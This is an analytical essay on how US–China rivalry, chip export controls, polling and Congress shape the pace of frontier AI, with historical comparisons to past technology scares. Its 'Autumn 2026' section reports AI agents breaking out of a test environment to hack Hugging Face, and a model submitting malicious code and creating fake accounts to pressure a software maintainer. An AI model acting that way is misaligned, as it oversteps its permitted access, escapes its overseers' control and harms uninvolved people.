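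The most direct test is whether the best models improve faster when several developers have similarly capable models, after allowing for growth in compute. The acceleration in Epoch AI's index in April 2024 fits this pattern, because it came just as GPT-4's long lead was ending. But reasoning models arrived at roughly the same time and could also explain the acceleration. Evidence that competitive pressure made OpenAI develop them sooner would greatly strengthen the case that the race contributed.

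## What the US–China contest has added and removed

Rivalry between the United States and China can change the pace of AI in ways that rivalry between companies can't, because governments can pay for research, waive rules and cut off the other side's chips. So far the contest has probably brought the world's frontier forward by two or three months at most and set Chinese developers back by three to nine months. Its largest effect may still be ahead, because American officials and company leaders cite competition with China as a reason not to slow down.

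### How far behind are Chinese models?

According to Epoch AI's index, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The gap widens and narrows because developers release models at irregular intervals. In July 2025, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 145 on the index. Google had reached 144 in March and OpenAI 147 in April, so Alibaba was three to four months behind. By early December the best Chinese score was still 145, and the gap had grown to more than seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

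A gap between American and Chinese models that looks trivial as a percentage can take months to close. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the two countries' best models 2.7% apart. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, were eight points behind the best closed ones. That gap was about 5% of the leaders' score and amounted to four months.

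The Chinese company Moonshot AI came close to the frontier in July 2026, when its Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. By September it had dropped to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the same firm's index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so part of that drop is due to the change. The article cites an Epoch AI estimate that an earlier pair of models was six to seven months apart, and suggests that the gap may be heading for nine.

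The gap is wider in hacking. American and British government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). In one of the tests, a model is given a known software flaw and has to try to build a working attack from it (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

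### Spending and safety

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a House committee on competition with China. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend $53 billion over three years, less than Microsoft spent in 2025.

Most American investment in AI would probably have happened without competition from China. The leading American developers are within weeks or a few months of each other, so each is under more pressure from the others than from a Chinese company seven months behind. China's six leading AI firms also earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Even if a tenth of the world's AI compute existed only because of the contest, losing it would set the frontier back by about six weeks. The real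 effect is probably smaller, because extra orders can't produce extra chips while TSMC's fabs are full.

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would bring forward some releases. That does not necessarily mean OpenAI's research sped up, and OpenAI might have reacted the same way to an equally good model from California.

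The Trump administration has used the race to justify its policies more openly than the companies have. Arbel and Tokson recount that the president withdrew a Biden-era order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies. The administration then published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race," which called for less red tape. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. Faster permits make compute available sooner only where chips would otherwise have waited for a building or a power connection. The administration might have cut these rules even without the race, because the president objects to AI regulation in general.

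Some developers have cited competition when weakening their safety commitments. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. Dropping the pledge opened a market to Google but did not obviously speed up the arrival of its best model. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That condition applies to any developer, including OpenAI's American rivals.

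Rivalry could affect the pace much more by preventing a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. With a seven-month lead, American developers could work at half speed for 14 months before a Chinese developer at full speed caught up. They might have longer, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy.

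A longer lead may not make Americans more willing to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. If fear of China prevents a year-long slowdown, the contest speeds up AI development by several months, far more than it does through any effect on spending. But nobody has shown that American developers would have slowed down without the contest, and competition among them would still discourage it.

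### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed slower chips that the limits didn't cover, and a year later the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), revised the limits.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) loosened its policy on exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It had presumed it would refuse license applications, but now it reviews them case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company can ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers. It also can't divert factory capacity from equally or more advanced chips for American use. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the H200 is almost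 six times as powerful as the H20, the chip that Nvidia had sold in China in limited quantities.

Few Chinese companies have ordered the H200 chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that it was still the best chip China could license, and that orders were scarce because Chinese companies were trying to build their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

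Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. A November 16 rule targets this practice, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters now need a license to supply any data center worldwide that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s. They also need one for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Operators who already serve such Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts computing for recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users. This exemption could become a loophole if regulators can't tell what rented chips are being used for.

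Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that Asian data centers now have spare computing capacity. Leaving those chips idle slows AI development in China without speeding it up elsewhere, at least until other customers rent them.

### How much compute China lost

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ because they include different chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Its trade data, which include chips made in China, give about 10%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gets about an eighth by adding chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud.

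Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of chips into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total stock. If that stock normally grows 2.5-fold a year, the smuggled third is worth about five months of growth.

Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. The table compares three possible values for China's share with the 10% in Epoch AI's trade data. It assumes that world output would have been the same and that every chip China lost went to the United States, which has 72%.

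| China's share without controls | Chinese compute set back by | American compute brought forward by |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 months | 1 month |
| 20% | 9 months | 2 months |
| 25% | 12 months | 3 months |

A share of 15% to 20% seems most plausible, because Chinese companies had much less money to spend. If k, the share of progress that depends on growth in compute, is between 0.6 and 1, the controls have delayed Chinese models by three to nine months and brought American ones forward by a few weeks to two months. So the controls, which were meant to slow China, may also have slightly sped up progress at the world's frontier.

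Analysis from the Institute for Progress partly supports treating the chip supply as fixed. The H200 needs the same kind of memory as Nvidia's newer B200, so if memory makers can't expand production, every 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. But memory makers and fabs can expand over four years, and Chinese orders might have persuaded them to do so. In that case, American developers gained less than the table suggests.

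The figure for China is probably in the lower half of the range. The American lead in compute equals more than two years of growth, yet Chinese models are only about seven months behind. This is partly because much of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI notes, is not held by the top developers. Chinese companies have also found ways to use fewer chips.

### How DeepSeek and Huawei responded

DeepSeek developed a way for a model to attend to only part of a long text at each step, which saves computing power and memory, and other Chinese developers adopted it. Moonshot AI stores the numbers inside its models less precisely, so the models run on less hardware. Chan thinks Chinese developers put more effort into such savings than American ones do, because they have to.

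Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and doesn't explain all of China's progress. But because of distillation, a chip shortage delays a follower less than it would delay the leader. If American developers block distillation, the shortage will delay Chinese developers more.

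The controls have clearly sped up the growth of China's chip industry. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but domestic companies held 41% of it in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those sales. Huawei links large numbers of weaker chips into one system, which works but uses more electricity. DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips.

Huawei can't yet get enough chips made. Chinese fabs can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they print fine circuits in several passes on older ones, which ruins more chips and raises costs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, using generous assumptions about Huawei's output, estimates 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China is making many more chips each year but falling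 further behind, because Nvidia is growing faster.

Chan expects export controls to slow China in the near term and possibly speed up its chipmaking later. Based on the projections, any such speedup would probably come after 2028. Even then, more Chinese chips would advance the global AI frontier only if Chinese developers reached it.

China has retaliated by restricting mineral exports. In 2023 it began controlling exports of gallium and germanium, which are used in some chips, and in 2025 it added several rare earths. Under a deal that Trump and Xi reached on October 30, 2025, China promised to effectively eliminate its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals and to stop retaliating against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). In September 2026 the two countries discussed extending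 an earlier trade arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The mineral controls have not visibly delayed AI, since TSMC later had a record quarter. A complete embargo would be more dangerous than the helium shortage during the Iran war. Chipmakers could again outbid other buyers, but only for what refiners outside China could supply.

### Is China running the same race?

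The AI Action Plan describes a contest for "global dominance." Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that compute will probably determine who wins, because developers with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments. On this view, controls are working if they widen the American lead in chips.

Chan doubts that China is pursuing the same goal. He told the committee that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) also finds that China focuses on deploying AI, and links this largely to American export controls. Chinese companies offer cheap models that are nearly as capable as the most advanced ones, and Chinese manufacturers supply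 the networks and devices that run them.

If a lack of chips explains China's strategy, though, more chips might change it. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI. The weak demand for H200s is some evidence for Chan's view, because a government determined to reach superintelligence first would presumably want every chip it could get. But a government preparing for a long contest might also refuse American chips to make sure its own chip industry had customers. The best test would be whether Chinese developers use a large new supply of compute to serve more customers or to train much bigger models.

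Arbel and Tokson think that believing in a race can create one. Each government sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, which seems to confirm the other's fears. China could therefore speed up American AI development without trying to reach superintelligence. American policy depends on what officials believe about China, and Qian argues that many of them mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

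### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect the contest to limit itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. They argue that if a state saw a rival building AI powerful enough to dominate it, it would first spy on the project, then use cyberattacks to spoil training runs or disable equipment. If that failed, it might bomb the data centers. They expect the threat of this response to keep every state from making an open bid for superintelligence. The paper recommends making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centers away from cities.

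Critics at the research organizations RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that the threat would be reliable. A state may not be able to tell how close a rival is, especially if the decisive progress is in software. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, the warning may come too late. Developers can also keep copies of their models and move work between sites. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, whereas this scheme requires it to strike first, in peacetime, at a project that may turn out to be harmless.

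Defenders can reply that deterrence doesn't need certainty, because even a fair chance of losing a project worth tens of billions of dollars should make a government cautious. But a government might instead respond to the threat by hiding its project or rushing to finish it. Arbel and Tokson warn that a state afraid of a rival's AI might consider a preemptive strike, possibly a nuclear one.

The delay from sabotage would depend mostly on whether the attacks continued. An attack that ruined a three-month training run might set one developer back three months, but it would hardly delay the frontier if a competitor was close behind. Destroying half of the leading developers' chips would delay their compute by nine months, as would a government requisition of the same size. A sustained campaign that stopped their compute from growing for a year would delay their compute by about 12 months and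 the ability of their models by seven to 12. American sabotage of Chinese projects would not delay the frontier while the best models are American.

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf showed that physical attacks are possible. Spreading chips over smaller, protected sites, as the UAE plans to do, could also slow development. But after an attack on its data centers, a government might pay for replacements and give AI companies priority for chips and power.

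### What the talks bind

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). At their September summit in Washington, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit the two sides only to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to create the channel. By mid-November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or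 what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit, in Shenzhen, that he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

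After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Trump also called minimal safeguards a good thing but said he and Xi had not discussed what those would be, according to iDNES.cz's *Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o AI*.

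None of these understandings limits compute, training or the release of models, so forecasters have no reason to expect a delay from them. The US tightened its chip controls again two days before the Shenzhen summit opened. An agreement could delay AI if it capped something developers need, such as the compute for a training run, and let each government verify how the other's data centers were being used. The two presidents' next chance to negotiate one is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

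## How public fear becomes law, and what stops it

With no limits coming from the talks with Beijing, a binding limit on American developers would have to come from American law. Most Americans said in 2026 that AI was developing too fast, but by early December Congress had passed no law to slow it.

Public worry usually has to pass through six steps before it slows development, and it can stall at any of them.

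| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Many people want a restriction | Support shrinks when the question names a cost |
| Importance | Voters choose candidates partly because of it | Other issues matter more to them |
| Trigger | An event makes the danger feel urgent | The event hurts nobody, or people forget it |
| Bill | Lawmakers agree on a remedy | The bill addresses a different worry |
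| Passage | Both chambers and the president accept it | A Senate minority or a veto blocks it |
| Enforcement | Developers change what they do | Courts, exemptions or a lack of inspectors weaken it |

### What the polls measured

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast," 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The interviews took place from September 24 to 28, after weeks of alarming news about AI (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026).

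The news doesn't seem to have changed many minds about the pace of AI. In 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down, according to a poll of 1,001 people described in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, while 16% chose "not sure." YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. A majority has therefore favored a slower pace for about three years, but no law has imposed one.

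The gap between the parties may have changed more. Around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In the September AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Part of the difference may come from the pollsters' methods. If the split is real, it matters a great deal, because a bill that President Trump opposes would need many Republican votes.

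Estimates of how many people fear extinction depend even more on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The sample was 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. A Politico poll instead asked people to rate the size of the risk, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). YouGov asked about technology in general. A poll by the magazine The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

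| What pollsters asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? (Quinnipiac) | 1,202 adults, September 24–27 | 73%, including 38% "very concerned" |
| How big is the risk that AI destroys humanity? (Politico) | 2,064 adults, September 13–15 | 63% said moderate or higher |
| Are you concerned that a technology will end the human race? (YouGov) | US adults | 41% |
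| Is human extinction because of AI likely? (The Argument) | 3,008 registered voters, May 29–June 3 | 27% |

People can be somewhat concerned about something they think is very unlikely. The 73% is a fair measure of unease, but the 27% is closer to the share who expect a catastrophe.

Support for a remedy varies in the same way. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When it offered four choices about pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Politico poll, 48% favored a pause and 31% opposed one. A large majority supports some kind of safety rule, but at most a bare majority supports a halt.

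Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys to see how much the way of asking matters. Many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, as 37% did when Pew let them say they were equally excited and concerned. But in all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive.

### How much voters care

Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't affect votes. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it eleventh of 16 issues. The economy was first with 84%.

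Even 44% overstates how much voters care about AI, because people could call as many issues important as they liked. When The Argument let voters choose only two, 6% chose AI. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* asks Americans to name the country's top problem without showing them a list, and about 1% mention the advance of computers and technology. Among voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten still left AI out of their top two. Those who did so made up 25% of all voters polled.

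Jain expects this to change quickly if the danger becomes real to people, and compares it to abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. The comparison suggests that forecasts shouldn't treat today's low figures as permanent, and that the change would follow a shock, though nobody can predict when.

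### Jobs, power bills, children and extinction

"Fear of AI" covers several worries, which lead to different laws. Jobs worry more people than extinction does, at least on the stricter measures. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. A government could calm this fear by paying to retrain workers or guaranteeing jobs, without restricting how AI models are trained.

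Power bills affect politics more directly, because people can see them and know whom to blame. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data center nearby. Support fell to 23% if the center added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who backed data centers in their area, and only 8% liked them. Republicans disliked such leaders too, by 44% to 14%. This is the one AI issue on which a politician can clearly lose votes in either party, and it affects the supply of compute.

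In the YouGov survey on technology, 79% were concerned about its effect on children's development, almost twice the share who feared it would end the human race. Parents can picture the harm, and companies have trouble defending it. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The House vote was 409 to 2. The law shows that Congress can act on AI when victims are easy to identify, but it does nothing to slow the development of the most capable models.

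Fear of extinction is the fear most likely to produce a limit on training, but it has the least influence on voters. Even people who worry about catastrophe may not be thinking of runaway AI. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Laws against misuse might satisfy the first group.

### Autumn 2026 in the United States

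Several triggers came close together. In July, as Pointer recounts, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking test with internet access and without safeguards. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

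In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei then wrote in favor of a slowdown, and The Blaze reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed it was time to pace development.

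These events frightened people without injuring anyone. They also came from tests, leaks and resignations, which most voters hear about second-hand. That may be why attention rose while the share of people saying AI was moving "too fast" stayed about the same.

Progressive Democrats responded on September 23 by presenting a bill to ban superintelligence, as Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. But Congress soon went into recess for the midterm elections, and Pointer found no AI bill likely to advance soon.

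| Response | Status by early December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on superintelligence | A bill, not passed | No |
| Accord between AI companies and the White House on internal and external reviews | Signed | No, voluntary |
| OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A company decision | No |
| Pledge to protect households from higher power bills | Offered to companies, utilities and governors | No, voluntary |
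| Local votes on data centers | Opponents won nearly all | Yes, in those places |

A voluntary step may change little. OpenAI, for example, planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it over safety concerns, then released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. Customers waited a few weeks longer for a better model, and nothing suggests that research stopped.

### What the midterms decided

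The Democrats won the House and the Senate on November 3. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* in Tom's Hardware.

AI did not decide the election. When exit pollsters asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in Gallup's last survey before the vote. About six in ten voters said Trump was a factor in their choice, and his approval was 38% in early results.

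Polls disagree on whether Democrats have a mandate on AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI, and voters trusted Democrats over Republicans on the issue by 42% to 29%. In an AP-NORC poll taken the same week, Democrats led by only 23% to 21%, and 39% trusted neither party. Quinnipiac counted people who saw no difference between the parties only if they volunteered that answer, so many of them probably named a party instead. The AP-NORC figures are therefore the better guide to how much credit Democrats would get for passing a law.

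The win still matters because the majority party chooses which bills reach a vote. From January, the sponsors of AI bills can hold hearings, call company executives to testify and attach AI rules to spending bills that the president needs. None of that makes a law likely by itself, but it removes one of the places where a bill can fail unnoticed.

### Trump's changing statements

On September 14, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force," led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On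 November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

Trump became much more willing to acknowledge a problem, but his position on binding rules hardly changed. Everything he offered in the autumn was voluntary or advisory. At a White House lunch, company executives promised to "self-police," and Trump decided that the technology needed a better name. He had political reasons to sound more careful, since 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI. It is easier to answer that criticism with a task force and a friendlier tone than with a law.

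The president's remarks suggest he doesn't mind guardrails, so he could sign a mild bill that requires testing or incident reports, especially if the largest companies supported it. A limit on training would contradict what he said on November 19.

### Votes, vetoes and money

If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The Democrats' majorities are too small for either, so any strict law before Trump's term ends in January 2029 needs his consent or enough Republican votes to override him.

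AI companies and their investors have tried to prevent such a revolt. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*. Nobody has shown how many votes in Congress this spending changed. Election money usually has the most influence on issues that voters don't follow closely, because politicians can side with donors on them without losing much support. According to the polls above, voters follow local data centers closely but not rules for frontier training.

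Companies find it easier to block a law than to pass one. In May 2025 the US House approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which developers had good reason to welcome, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The industry is also divided. When some developers publicly ask for a slower pace, it is harder for lobbyists to argue that any limit would be ruinous. However, a company can support regulation in general and still oppose each actual bill.

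### "China will win"

The argument that regulation would let China win does more than money to stop strict bills, because it lets politicians oppose them in the name of safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces how officials and companies have used this argument. Announcing a 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. In submissions to the White House that year, OpenAI warned that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

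Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He accepts national security as a goal but thinks deregulation would achieve it only if three assumptions were true.

Abiri disputes three arguments against regulating AI. The first is that speed produces a lasting lead. He answers that AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last, and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second is that rules slow innovation a great deal. Drawing mostly on studies of environmental regulation, he replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that being ahead without rules makes a country safer. Abiri thinks it makes the country less safe, because a lack of rules makes cyberattacks and disinformation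 easier in the near term, later gives more people access to biological weapons, and eventually encourages governments to deploy AI they can't control.

When each country drops its safeguards because the other might, both end up less safe, which explains the paper's title. Abiri sees a milder version of this in Beijing. China's final 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft, partly to help domestic companies. But they kept security assessments and strict content controls, so the American claim that China has no AI rules is wrong.

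A defender of deregulation has a good reply to the first assumption. Even a gap of a few percent can mean a lead of several months, and those months could matter more in 2027 than in 2024 if AI increasingly speeds up AI research. Abiri wrote before much of the evidence for that acceleration appeared.

The dispute over the second assumption matters most for timelines. Carmakers could meet pollution limits by designing cleaner engines, but no invention would let a developer legally carry out a training run that the law forbids. Abiri's evidence therefore supports rules on testing, reporting and security far better than it supports a pause. If he is right that good rules slow development only a little, they won't delay AI much either. Supporters of a law meant to gain time have to admit that it will slow developers down, and argue that the danger justifies doing so.

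The reply to the third assumption is that American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. If they built dangerous AI anyway, the United States would face the same danger with less influence over it. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one to modest rules. If safety rules made American developers 10% slower and Chinese developers kept their full speed, the average American lead of seven months would take 70 months to disappear.

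Voters are less persuaded than officials by the argument that the United States must stay ahead of China, but their answers depend heavily on how pollsters word the question. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll of 1,001 voters, eight in ten chose careful development over rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though they also wanted to slow it down, so politicians can cite a poll for either position. The public seems to want a slowdown that doesn't help China gain ground, and a law that clearly helped China might lose much of its support.

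### Reactors, crops and gene splicing

Three earlier scares show what happens when public fear does reach the law, or gets close.

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. Regulators stopped issuing new operating licenses for about a year, then required expensive safety changes. They did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012.

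The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 explains only part of the decline in American reactor building. Utilities had already cut their orders from about 40 reactors in 1973 to two in 1978, because costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Existing projects continued after the accident, and the number of working reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990. Fear and cost together stopped the next generation of plants, but a forecast of less nuclear power in the 1980s would have been wrong.

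Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops began without an accident involving them. In 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of saying that beef was safe. Genetically modified soybeans from the United States arrived in European ports the same year. People who had just lost trust in food regulators had little reason to believe their assurances that the soybeans were safe.

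The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops from October 1998 to May 2004, although it had passed no ban. Each crop needed approval, and a group of governments made clear that they would block it. The World Trade Organization ruled against the delay in 2006, but supermarkets had already removed modified ingredients and farmers had few buyers. In 2019 European farmers grew about 110,000 hectares of modified crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million.

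Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, had the opposite outcome. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments because they might create dangerous microbes. Scientists complied for about seven months. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions matched to the risk.

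In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT. It allowed them again early the next year, after a panel of residents studied the risks. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research and passed none. The National Institutes of Health had issued rules for the laboratories it funded, but began to relax them within three years because the feared accidents hadn't happened.

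| Case | Restriction | How long it lasted | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Costlier licensing, no new construction approved | More than 30 years | High costs, cheaper coal and gas |
| Modified crops, Europe | No approvals, then few buyers | Over 5 years for approvals, decades for planting | Governments could block, shoppers had alternatives |
| Recombinant DNA, United States | Voluntary halt, then safety rules | 7 months for the halt | Experts agreed on precautions, no accidents followed |

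### When restrictions last

In the two cases where restrictions lasted, deadlock favored the opponents, because a reactor needs a license and a modified crop needed approval before reaching the market. But recombinant DNA research continued when Congress failed to agree. American AI developers don't need a federal license to train a model, so delays in Congress help them, as they helped the biologists.

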